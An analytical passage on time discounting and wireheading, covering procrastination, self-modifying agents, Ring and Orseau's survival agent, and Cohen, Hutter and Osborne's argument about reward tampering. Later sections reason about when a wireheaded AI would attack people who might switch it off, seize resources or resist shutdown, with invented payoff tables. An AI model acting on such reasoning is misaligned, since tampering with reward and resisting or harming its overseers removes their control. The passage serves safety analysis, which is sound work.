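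The usual shortcut of folding risk into a single discount factor also fails here, because the agent's choice changes the risk. The combined yearly weight is 0.98γ in ordinary life and 0.5γ under the electrode. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a more general reason to let the factor vary. It starts from seven axioms of rational planning, including that a plan the agent prefers before acting should still be preferable afterwards. From these it derives a discount factor that can depend on the agent's state and action, so the agent need not use the same factor for every life it might lead. The factor can exceed 1 temporarily, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

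Poor foresight can also look like impatience. A weak chess program that searches only a few moves ahead may take a pawn and lose the game later, although it scores a win in 50 moves as highly as a win in five. One might call this discounting, since the program ignores distant consequences, and a faster computer would make it behave more patiently. But a program that can't search to the end of a game can still estimate who is likely to win. Similarly, a hedonist that can't foresee its life in 30 years has no reason to count those years as worth nothing, and should estimate their value as best it can. People do roughly this when they put up with years of school for a later income.

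The remedy for a reckless choice depends on its cause. Better forecasts might persuade a short-sighted hedonist to refuse a dangerous electrode, and a safer life might persuade one that expects to die soon. An agent with strong pure time preference would accept the electrode even with complete knowledge of it and a perfectly safe life.

### Planning horizons

Suppose an agent has a limited planning horizon but doesn't otherwise discount. It must make one permanent choice now, between ordinary life and the dangerous electrode. Over 25 years, ordinary life is worth 19.8 units and wireheading almost exactly 20, so the agent chooses wireheading. Over 26 years, ordinary life is worth 20.4, so the agent chooses ordinary life. Nearly all the pleasure of wireheading comes in the first few years, while the pleasure of ordinary life accumulates slowly, so a longer horizon favours ordinary life.

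The result changes if the agent can decide when to start. Suppose it will stop caring at a fixed date. With five years left, starting at once is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 = 19.375 units. One more ordinary year followed by four years of wireheading is worth the same, 1 + 0.98 × 18.75 = 19.375. With more than five years left, waiting is better, and with fewer, starting at once is better. The best plan is therefore to live an ordinary life and start wireheading when four or five years are left.

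Suppose instead that the horizon moves with the agent, so that it always counts the next ten years. Its best plan is to live normally for about five years and then wirehead, which it expects to be worth 22.3 units. But a year later its best plan is still to start in about five years, and it keeps postponing in this way, so it never starts. Over any ten years it gets about 9.1 units, when it could have had 20 by starting at once. That is a bad result by its own ten-year standard, though someone who counted its whole life equally would think it was lucky never to have started.

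Lattimore and Hutter construct a simpler example of the same failure. At each step an agent can wait or take a reward, which grows with waiting from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only rewards at the current step and the next prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. It then prefers 3/4 at the next step to 2/3 now, so it waits again, and it continues this way forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts exponentially eventually takes the reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting two steps for 3/4 is worth 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61 and waiting three steps for 4/5 is worth only 0.58, so the agent takes the reward after two steps.

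A moving horizon causes trouble because the relative weights of different years change as time passes. A year just beyond the horizon has no weight today, but will have full weight next year. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's preferences are consistent over time exactly when its later weights are its original weights multiplied by some constant. If the relative weight of two dates changes, one can choose a reward at each date so that the agent prefers the earlier reward today and the later reward next year, or the reverse. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting avoids this, because it multiplies the weight by the same factor for every further step. An agent with a fixed end date is also consistent, because its weights are tied to specific dates and don't change as time passes.

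Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from consistency do little harm, because an agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights over time. An exponential discounter therefore loses little from rounding errors in γ or from cutting off its calculations at a sufficiently distant date.

### Can an agent put off wireheading for ever?

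Exponential discounting stops the postponement in Lattimore and Hutter's example because the reward can't grow beyond 1. Suppose instead that each year of waiting doubles the value of wireheading, perhaps because the technology keeps improving. If wireheading is worth V when the agent starts now, then waiting one year is worth:

a + γs × 2V

The agent waits if 2γsV is greater than V, so waiting is always better when γs is greater than 1/2. With a survival rate s of 0.98, any agent with a discount factor γ above about 0.51 will keep waiting.

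For an agent with γ = 0.9, for example, wireheading now is worth 18.2 units. Waiting one year for a better electrode raises the value of its plan to 33.1, and waiting two years raises it to 58.5. But if the agent postpones for the same reason every year, it never starts, and it gets only the 8.5 units of an ordinary life. It has a 50% chance of dying within about 34 years.

Slower progress can have the same effect on a patient agent. Once V is large, the ordinary pleasure from a year of waiting hardly matters, and waiting is better if the value of wireheading grows by more than a factor of 1/(γs) a year. An agent with γ = 0.99 will keep waiting for improvements of more than about 3.1% a year, while one with γ = 0.8 needs more than about 28%. A patient hedonist can therefore keep putting off wireheading even though it always believes that wireheading is the best thing it could do.

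There is no best start date here, because waiting another year is always better. An exponential discounter can foresee this, and its preferences between any two dates never change, but that doesn't help it choose. It could decide to start once the electrode is good enough. Any such date is arbitrary, but starting on almost any date is better than never starting. In practice, there would probably be a best date, because a brain can't feel twice as much pleasure every year without limit. If the improvement stopped after 20 years, the agent would have no reason to wait longer and would start then.

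Researchers on self-improving AI have studied a similar problem, the procrastination paradox. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents, each of which can press a button. They want someone to press it eventually but don't care when. Each agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will, in which case it may press or not.

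The rules don't guarantee that anyone will press, although they seem to. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were below 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1 and contradict the assumption. The same argument works for every agent in the line, so each must be certain that it or a later agent will press. But if they are all certain of this, none of them has to press, and the rules allow for nobody ever pressing.

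These agents gain nothing by waiting. They fail because each relies on the next, and none has a reason to act that doesn't depend on a later one. The hedonist with the improving electrode does gain from each year's wait, provided it starts afterwards. In both cases, waiting looks safe at every step but achieves nothing if the agent chooses it every time.

A commenter on the post notes that someone does press the button in a finite universe, because the last agent in line has nobody to rely on. Another remedy discussed in the post is to make sufficiently late actions matter very little, as discounting usually does, which would give the agents a reason to act soon. This wouldn't help the hedonist whose electrode doubles in value each year, because the value grows faster than discounting reduces it.

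### Hyperbolic discounting

A hyperbolic discounter can plan to abstain from wireheading and then change its mind when the electrode comes within reach. Suppose it weights pleasure D days away by 1/(1 + kD), with k = 1 per day. A session with the electrode would give it 10 units of pleasure. If it skips the session, it gets 30 units ten days later, from things the session's after-effects would have spoiled.

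When the session is D days away, the agent values it at 10/(1 + D) and values abstaining at 30/(11 + D). These change as follows:

| Days until the session | Value of the session | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 2.73 |

The agent prefers to abstain until four days before the session, when it values the two options equally. After that it prefers the session, which seems almost four times as good by the day itself. The preference changes because the session's value rises faster, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the electrode. Going from ten days away to zero multiplies the session's weight by 11, while going from 20 days away to ten less than doubles the weight of the later pleasure.

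An exponential discounter wouldn't reverse in this way. It compares 10 with 30γ¹⁰, and both values are multiplied by the same factor however far away the session is, so their order stays the same. It plans to abstain if its daily γ is above about 0.896 and to take the session if γ is lower, and it follows its plan in either case.

People show the same kind of reversal with money. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow. I chose a discount rate of k = 1 per day to keep the sums simple, but it is steep. Finding out how steeply animals discount brain stimulation, and whether steep discounting helps explain addiction, requires experiments.

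Hyperbolic discounting favours pleasure that comes soon, so it doesn't always favour wireheading. Suppose an operation to install an electrode would cause 5 units of pain on the day and bring 8 units of pleasure the day after. With k = 1, having it today is worth −5 + 8/2 = −1. Having it tomorrow is worth −5/2 + 8/3, or about 0.17. The agent plans to have the operation tomorrow, but the next day it postpones it again. If wireheading needs an unpleasant operation or years of saving, the agent may keep putting it off, even though it always intends to do it soon.

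*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports procrastination of this sort in a simulated agent with full knowledge of a small environment. At every step, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or start a sequence of six steps that gave no reward until the last, which gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward gave a total of 792, compared with 33,000 for always working towards the large one.

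With exponential discounting, the agent took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and pursued the large ones when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it wavered, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to errors in its planning method, a random search that only approximates the best plan. They detected no inconsistent choices at any γ. With hyperbolic discounting and a k of 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then pursue the large one, but it never pursued the large one.

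That shows what procrastination looks like in a planning program, but the value of 1.8 is doubtful. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent became more far-sighted when k was above 1.8. Their formula implies the opposite, since a higher k reduces the weight of every delayed reward, and Lattimore and Hutter describe a low k as far-sighted. The formula doesn't predict procrastination at 1.8 either. Under it, the large reward six steps away is worth about 85, while taking the reward of 4 first and collecting the large one a step later is worth about 78, so an exact planner would have set off at once. The search method or the code may have caused the delay.

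Lamont and colleagues also tried a discount function that makes an agent more patient as it ages while keeping its preferences consistent. The agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then a mix of small and large ones, and finally pursued only large ones, earning a total of 15,412. It missed just over half of the possible reward because of its early impatience, but this did no lasting harm because it could leave the small reward at any time. A hedonist whose patience grew in the same way might die before benefiting from it if, while still impatient, it used an electrode that killed half its users each year.

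### Naive and sophisticated agents

An agent whose preferences will change can be naive or sophisticated. A naive agent assumes that it will carry out its present plans. Ten days before the session, it intends to abstain, so it takes no precautions, but then it uses the electrode. A sophisticated agent knows in advance that it will want the session when the time comes.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two options for a sophisticated agent. It can precommit, which means arranging matters so that it will later have to do what it wants now. If it can't, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, which economists call consistent planning.

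The hyperbolic hedonist could precommit by giving the electrode's switch to a friend. Ten days before the session, it values abstaining 0.52 units more than the session, so it would give up as much as 0.52 units of immediate pleasure for a reliable lock. Four days before, it would give up nothing for the lock, and after that it would give up pleasure to have the lock removed. A lock it can undo at the last minute is therefore useless, because by then it would give up several units of pleasure to get to the switch.

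If no lock is available, a sophisticated hedonist has to assume that it will use the electrode and plan accordingly. For instance, it shouldn't buy a non-refundable ticket to a concert the following week if it will feel too ill to enjoy the concert. A naive agent would also use the electrode, but it would lose more because it would have bought the ticket and wasted it.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for such commitments to non-exponential discounting. People had noticed the behaviour much earlier. Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* mentions the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts, although keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper. A hedonist might likewise rent an electrode by the hour at a high price to avoid having it in the house.

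The agent could also try to decide about many sessions at once. Suppose there is a session every ten days, starting today, and that skipping any of them brings 30 units ten days after it. The agent takes today's session if it considers that one alone, but if it decides about all of them together, the distant sessions count in favour of abstaining. With k = 1, however, it would need to decide about nearly 100 sessions together, spanning more than two and a half years, before it preferred to abstain. It would also have to believe that making an exception today would make it give in on all the later occasions, and it would have a strong incentive to make that exception.

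Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models a person who is only partly aware of her self-control problems and chooses from several options. A partly aware hedonist might underestimate how much it will want the session and so buy a lock that is too weak.

Awareness doesn't always determine what an agent should do. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's later selves as players in a game, each of which makes one choice according to its own weights. They prove that there is always at least one policy that no self would have a reason to break if the others kept to it, but there may be several. In their example of the growing reward, the agent with a two-step horizon can follow either of two such policies, taking the reward at odd steps or taking it at even steps. The first gives it 1/2 immediately, and the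 second gives it 2/3 after one step. Both are much better than waiting for ever. The first self would prefer the second policy, but the theory doesn't determine which one the agent follows.

### Could the agent rewrite its own discounting?

A program might be able to influence its later selves more directly, by editing its own utility function. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an AI that gives pleasure or resources t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). To make its future choices agree with its present ones, it could change the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the edit. This keeps the relative weights of future dates as they were on the day of the edit.

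The hedonist could use this edit to avoid the session. If it makes the edit ten days before, then on the day of the session m is 10, so it gives immediate pleasure a weight of 1/11 and pleasure ten days later a weight of 1/21. The session is still worth 0.91 and abstaining is still worth 1.43, so it abstains. The edit preserves whatever preference the agent has when it makes the edit, so if the hedonist waited until two days before the session, it would preserve its preference for the session instead.

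Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not make the edit. Its designers may have prevented it, or the AI may dislike changing itself. The AI may also have easier ways to control its later self, such as reducing that self's intelligence or the information it receives. A later self that knew it had been weakened might follow its predecessor's instructions because it could no longer trust its own judgement. Miller and Yampolskiy admit that this is risky, because a weakened agent may make bad decisions about everything else.

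They stress that changing preferences aren't irrational in the economist's sense. At each moment the agent can have a complete and coherent ranking of its options and choose the best one, and its rankings can differ between moments just as two rational people's can. A hyperbolic hedonist can therefore be a maximiser at every moment and still end up with less pleasure than it could have had, judged by any of its own standards, as happens to the agent that never has its operation.

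Miller and Yampolskiy also think that an AI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have inconsistent preferences, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. This argument is weak because we can't infer from the number of inconsistent discount functions how likely training is to produce one. For example, someone who borrows and lends freely at a fixed interest rate has a reason to discount money exponentially, as Miller and Yampolskiy point out. This reason doesn't apply directly to a hedonist, because nobody can lend pleasure at interest.

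### Imperfect agents that modify themselves

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only create successors that do the same. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) find in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that if the agent is slightly imperfect, heavy discounting can make self-modification much more dangerous.

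Their agent always chooses a plan whose value is within some small amount ε of the best available. Now suppose it changes itself in a way that will cause a loss of δ from step t onwards, measured at that step. Today, the agent gives that loss a weight of only γ^(t−1), so the change is within its margin of error whenever:

γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε

The loss can therefore be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. It can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most discounted utility the agent could have had, because utility is at most 1 per step.

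Suppose ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10 units, and the limit allows it to lose all of this after 66 steps. With γ = 0.99, the most it can lose is 100 units, but losing all of it takes more than 900 steps. So an impatient agent can ruin its future much sooner through a change that looks almost harmless at the time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly.

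By its own discounted standard, the agent has lost very little, at most ε. But the loss matters to someone who cares about the later steps in their own right. This might be a designer who gave the agent a low γ only to simplify its calculations, or the agent itself once it reaches those steps.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this growing loss. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that chooses perfectly but has a lower γ than it should. It may choose badly by the correct standard, but its ability to modify itself doesn't increase the worst-case loss, and its performance doesn't deteriorate over time. The same is true of a perfect chooser with slightly mistaken beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. The loss grows only if the agent makes errors in choosing, which heavy discounting allows to become large at later dates.

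These results cover changes to how an agent makes decisions, which Tětek and colleagues assume have no direct effect on its utility. An electrode does give a hedonist pleasure directly, but its current could easily also make the agent a little worse at planning. An imperfect and impatient hedonist might accept that side effect because its worst consequences were far away, even if the damage would eventually leave it unable to keep its electrode working.

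## What would a wireheaded agent with a long time horizon do?

A wireheaded agent still has decisions to make if it cares about the future. Suppose an electrode gives it 10 units of pleasure a year, the most it can feel, and there is a 2% chance each year that death or a broken wire will end this for good. The agent can't increase its yearly pleasure, but it can try to make it last longer. It can expect an average of 50 years of bliss, worth 500 units if it doesn't discount future pleasure. Halving the risk to 1% would double that to 1,000.

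An impatient agent values safety less. With γ = 0.9, halving the risk raises the value of the agent's future from 84.7 units to 91.7. That gain of 7 units is less than the 10 it would lose by spending a joyless year improving the wiring, so it wouldn't do the work. With γ = 0.99, the gain is 167 units, so it would. If the agent could do the work without leaving its bliss, it would lose nothing, and any agent that cared about the future at all would have a reason to do it.

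So it matters whether a wireheaded agent can still think and act. The reward maximiser that Ring and Orseau describe can do both, because its delusion box replaces only the reward.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau go on to make this agent mortal. They place its program in the world, where both the agent and its environment can rewrite it. At each step the agent chooses what the delusion box will do, how to act in the world, and what its own program will be next. They compare it with a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. Both agents count the same number of future steps equally. The argument that they behave identically goes like this:

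1. The reward maximiser knows exactly how its world works and acts optimally. As long as its original program is running, it sets the box to show a reward of 1.
2. The only program that can replace it is a "simpleton", which always does the same thing and makes the box show 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 when the original program is in place and 0 when it isn't.
4. That is exactly the survival agent's utility, so the two agents rank all plans in the same way.

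For example, a plan that keeps the program intact for nine of the next ten steps is worth 9 to either agent, and a plan that keeps it intact for six is worth 6.

The result assumes that there are only two possible programs and that the agent has nothing to learn. It also assumes that the box lets the agent see the true reward information alongside the false reward, so the agent can still detect danger while wireheading. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

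The most important case is the simpleton, a hypothetical third program that does nothing except keep the box showing 1. The reward maximiser would turn itself into the simpleton if doing so made the reward safer, while the survival agent would resist. The reward maximiser protects its own program only as a means of protecting its reward. A hedonist would likewise protect whatever its pleasure depends on, and it might be willing to lose the rest of its mind.

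An agent whose goal is to survive may also become timid. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it lives in such a world, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't find out if the action became harmless.

An agent also takes a risk when it changes itself. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, supposes that an agent can judge changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy. He concludes that a superintelligent machine, which would make trillions of decisions a second, would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on. But that follows only if the machine keeps editing its reward function. Even 100 edits would leave it only a 37% chance of avoiding a mistake, and a patient agent whose reward is already at the maximum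 has little reason to make that many.

The survival result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats death as equivalent to a reward of 0 at every later step. Death is therefore the worst outcome for the agent if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, a delusion box set to the maximum would give the agent the same reward as death. For a hedonist, zero means feeling neither pleasure nor pain, so a hedonist would lose a lot by dying if its electrode produces intense pleasure, but not if it only removes pain.

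### Would it take the world's resources?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would probably leave no room for people. Cohen and Hutter explain why in an article that The Decoder republished, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward.

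At first, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent concludes that its reward depends only on what the camera sees. From then on it tries to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce these risks a little further. The agent therefore competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth, leaving none for things like growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

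The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when learning is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that only the camera matters.
4. Testing that hypothesis costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
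6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some of these assumptions may fail. The third may not hold for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because it might find it much simpler to believe that reward comes from winning at chess than from a memory cell in a computer. The fourth fails if the agent is so short-sighted that even a brief experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists such "myopic" agents among the possible remedies. Cohen has also pointed out that an agent that knows it will never see another reward can't run the test. It might hedge by both putting a 1 in front of the camera and improving the world.

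Critics have objected that an agent trained by reward need not aim at reward. For example, a monk may understand that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because it would change what he cares about. Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what produces reward in each and act on it. Whichever side is right about trained AI systems, and whatever their time horizon, the objection doesn't apply to a hedonist, who, unlike the monk, has no goals besides pleasure.

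It is more doubtful that an agent that tampers with its reward would go on to take all the energy. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks people depends on what it expects from conflict compared with cooperation. An AI that might well lose has less reason to start a fight. This applies especially to a wireheaded agent, because it already has most of what it could win.

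Suppose the agent with the electrode can live peacefully with a 2% yearly risk of losing its bliss, or attack everyone who might switch it off. A successful attack cuts the risk to 0.1%, and a failed one ends its pleasure at once. The figures are invented, but they show how much patience matters:

| γ | Value of peace | Value after a successful attack | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
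| 0.50 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 84.7 | 99.1 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 336 | 910 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |

An impatient agent would attack only if it were almost sure to win, whereas a perfectly patient one would attack even with a 5% chance of winning. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's sixth assumption makes patience much less important, because an agent that is certain to win will attack at any discount factor γ above 0.

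Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that the danger comes from competence. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. In the table, that would mean keeping the agent's chance of success below the figure in the last column, which is much harder if the agent is patient.

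### Bliss, or bliss multiplied by time?

People who write about AI safety disagree about whether a wireheaded AI would defend itself. Some argue that an AI that wants to keep wireheading has a reason to destroy humanity, and even colonise the galaxy, to remove anything that might interrupt it. It might behave well for years until it was strong enough to do so. Others reply that this assumes the AI maximises bliss multiplied by time, when it might simply maximise bliss. They argue that humans find it natural to count duration because we evolved to preserve ourselves, but that a machine need not do the same. Even if it did want time to pass, it could set its own clock forward.

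Yampolskiy describes a real program, Eurisko, that wireheaded and then did nothing. Douglas Lenat developed it in the late 1970s to discover new ideas and improve its own rules. He sometimes left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. But Eurisko wasn't planning to protect its future reward, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent that does plan would do.

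The answer depends on how the agent adds up its pleasure:

- **Peak pleasure.** An agent that cares only about the best moment of its life values a second of perfect bliss as much as a century of it. Once it has had that second, it has no reason to defend itself or even to stay alive.
- **Summed pleasure.** An agent that adds up all its pleasure equally gains from every extra year. Cutting its yearly risk of death from one in a million to one in two million would double the value of its future, so it never runs out of reasons to make itself safer.
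- **Discounted pleasure.** An agent with γ below 1 also prefers to last, but it has less and less to gain. With γ = 0.99, perfect safety would be worth 1,000 units, and at a yearly risk of 0.01% the agent already has 990. It wouldn't give up even one year of bliss to remove the remaining risk, though it would still remove it if that were free.

The peak agent might therefore be harmless, as some people think, but only if it is sure that it has reached its peak. Suppose it is 99% sure that 10 is the most it can ever feel, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a larger brain would let it feel 20. The expected gain is only 0.1 units, but no other action offers more, so it would try to get the larger brain.

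A hedonistic utility maximiser by definition adds up its pleasure over time, so it wants to keep existing. Moving a clock forward wouldn't help it, because a false date adds no pleasure. Some people who doubt that duration matters ask why an AI should care how long its bliss lasts but not how much space it fills. The question is fair, but an agent that also counted volume would want a bigger brain as well as a longer life, which would make it more dangerous.

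Developers have little use for an AI that shuts down as soon as it can satisfy itself, and would probably keep adjusting the design until it no longer did. The systems that remained would tend to be those that care about continuing, although the idea of bliss doesn't itself determine which kind people would build.

### Short horizons and utility ceilings

Tim Tyler has suggested that a machine might wirehead safely if it had both a short planning horizon and a ceiling on its utility. It needs both because a machine with a ceiling but a long horizon resembles Ring and Orseau's survival agent. If the machine has a short horizon but no ceiling, it ignores the distant future but still takes whatever will raise its utility soon.

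If its reward counter has no ceiling, an agent could use ever more resources to increase the count. Yampolskiy describes a machine that converts all the matter in the universe into memory to store a larger number. A 64-bit counter can hold a number up to about 1.8 × 10^19. Each extra bit doubles the maximum, so another 64 bits raise it to about 3.4 × 10^38. The agent's situation is much like that of the electrode that doubles in value every year, except that the agent can collect its reward while it expands.

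A program clever enough to rewrite its counter might avoid this by adding a symbol for infinity, which takes up very little memory. That would be safer for everyone else, but a designer couldn't rely on it. The problem is less serious for a hedonist, which would want more resources only if they let it feel more pleasure.

The effect of a ceiling also depends on whether it applies to each year or to the agent's whole life. An agent limited to 10 units a year would still want more years. If the limit were 100 units over its whole life, the agent would be satisfied after ten years at that rate, and until then it would protect itself only in order to reach the total. Even then, it might keep going in case it had miscounted.

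A short horizon also leaves a loophole, because the agent may build other machines to work for it. It has little reason to give those machines the same limits if any trouble they cause will come after its horizon.

One proposal is to use wireheading as a safety device. The designer puts a source of endless pleasure inside the AI and protects it with a password. If the AI becomes clever enough to get past the password, it wireheads instead of doing something worse, and the designer can improve the protection and try again. But an AI with a long horizon could foresee that people would switch it off or rewrite it afterwards, and might kill them first. The device is safest in an AI that doesn't look far ahead or is too weak to overpower people.

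### What would a patient human want?

Human wireheads face a different problem, because their bliss tends to interfere with the work needed to sustain it. The patient hedonist who spent ten years making the electrode safer would also want to stay healthy and competent after switching it on.

The agent would also have to deal with adaptation. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson describes two kinds of negative feedback that pull people back towards their usual level of happiness. A pleasure weakens each time they repeat it, and when it stops they feel the opposite. For instance, too much of a calming drug leads to a long period of low-level anxiety.

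Suppose a daily session with a drug gives 10 units of pleasure the first time and 10% less each time after that, and the effect never recovers. Then even an endless series of sessions gives only 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 units in total. If an ordinary day gives 1 unit, a patient hedonist should stop after 22 sessions, because the next would give less than an ordinary day. Any withdrawal would be a reason to stop sooner.

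Gómez-Emilsson and Yampolskiy write that direct electrical stimulation of the brain avoids this tolerance. If so, adaptation is an argument against drugs but not against electrodes. But neither supports the claim with measurements of how the stimulation felt over time. An animal that presses a lever as eagerly as ever still wants the stimulation, but its pleasure may have faded.

Gómez-Emilsson objects to electrodes because mice and some people use them constantly and neglect food, sleep and their children. He adds that people find it easier to hold off when they already feel good, but he worries about "fast euphoria", the excited kind that stimulants produce. Someone who can normally imagine being old and save for retirement may, on methamphetamine, identify only with who they will be in the next three to nine hours. This may be the worst side effect for a patient hedonist, which could plan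 its wireheading with a γ of 0.99 and then become too impatient to maintain the equipment once the pleasure began.

His solution is to rotate between three kinds of pleasure. The first is fast euphoria. The second is slower and comes from opioids, massage or a hug. The third is "spiritual" and comes from philosophy, meditation or psychedelics. He imagines changing the brain so that feeling one kind temporarily weakens the response to it and makes the next kind easier to feel. His two fictional wireheads work with great zest in the morning, become creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and relax completely at night.

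Rotating between kinds of euphoria could give more pleasure in total. Suppose each kind gives 10 units of pleasure on the first day, then half as much each day as the day before, and recovers fully after two days' rest. Someone who stays with one kind never gets more than 20 units in total, while someone who rotates between three gets 10 units every day.

Nobody has built such a brain, and the evidence that moods could work this way is indirect. Gómez-Emilsson analysed how hundreds of thousands of users of a social network moved between 176 moods. People who reported feeling "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in positive moods longer than expected, and they often gave religious or spiritual reasons. This suggests that some happiness resists adaptation, but people with steady moods may be more likely to choose those words. The best rotation might also vary from person to person.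 Gómez-Emilsson cites a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens in which about 30% of people felt better when more energetic, 30% felt worse, and the rest showed no connection.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objects to crude wireheading because its uniform bliss gives people no warning when something goes wrong. He would rather raise the whole range of human feeling, so that people still felt better or worse but never bad. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) describes this as pain-free life "animated by gradients of bliss".

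Whether a hedonist would choose gradients of bliss over uniform bliss depends on its patience. Suppose uniform bliss gives 10 units a year but carries a 5% yearly risk of death, because the user ignores fires and infections. Gradients average 9 units a year with a 2% risk. A perfectly patient hedonist values uniform bliss at 200 units and gradients at 450. The two are equal at a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.8, and a less patient hedonist would choose uniform bliss.

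Another argument against crude wireheading is that wireheads would be outcompeted. Gómez-Emilsson credits Pearce with pointing out that people who refuse to have children out of compassion remove their genes from the population. He thinks that wireheads who can't earn a living will disappear in much the same way, and that "pure replicators", which don't care how they or anyone else feels, will replace them. He therefore wants wireheads to produce something that other people will pay for, such as knowledge of new states of mind.

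Crude wireheads are likely to be rare in the distant future because other agents would outbreed them, but an egoistic hedonist doesn't care who outbreeds it after its death. If it hoped to live for centuries, it would have to care, because it would need to earn money for electricity in competition with rivals that never stop working to enjoy themselves.

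## Would someone who maximises everyone's pleasure choose wireheading?

A hedonistic utilitarian counts everyone's pleasure, including that of people who don't exist yet, so unlike an egoistic hedonist, she can't ignore what happens after her death. She might think a world of safe, happy wireheads would be the best one possible and still refuse an electrode today, because she couldn't help build that world while absorbed in her own pleasure.

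### The cost of being unable to help

Suppose that an electrode would give a utilitarian 9 extra units of pleasure a year but leave her unable to work. If she abstains for 40 years, she gives up 360 units. Suppose also that her work would let one other person, who would otherwise have had an ordinary life, spend 50 years wireheading safely. That person gains 50 × 9 = 450 units. An egoist in her position would take the electrode, because none of the 450 units would be hers. The utilitarian should abstain, because that raises total pleasure by 90 units.

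A small discount reverses this, because the loss from abstaining starts at once and the gain starts 40 years later. If she discounts by 0.5% a year (γ = 0.995), the loss and the gain are each worth about 327 units today. At 1%, the loss is 298 units and the gain is 238, so she should take the electrode. But if her work could help ten people in this way, she should abstain at any rate below about 5.7%.

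In his half of Smart and Williams, Smart compares two brothers. One is easy-going and enjoys himself hugely. The other is ambitious and often discontented, but he may discover a remedy for some disease, which would let a great many easy-going people live contentedly. Someone who values only pleasure can therefore still prefer that there be people like the ambitious brother. A full-time wirehead is like the easy-going brother, but enjoys himself even more and does even less for others.

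The utilitarian has no objection to an electrode that leaves her as useful as before. She may be right to live like Smart's electrode operator, who does his share of work first, unless another hour's work would give other people more pleasure than an hour at the switch gives her. She should also count only the pleasure that her work adds. If a colleague would have done the same work in her absence, nobody gains from her 40 years without the electrode.

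### Is it fair to count later pleasure for less?

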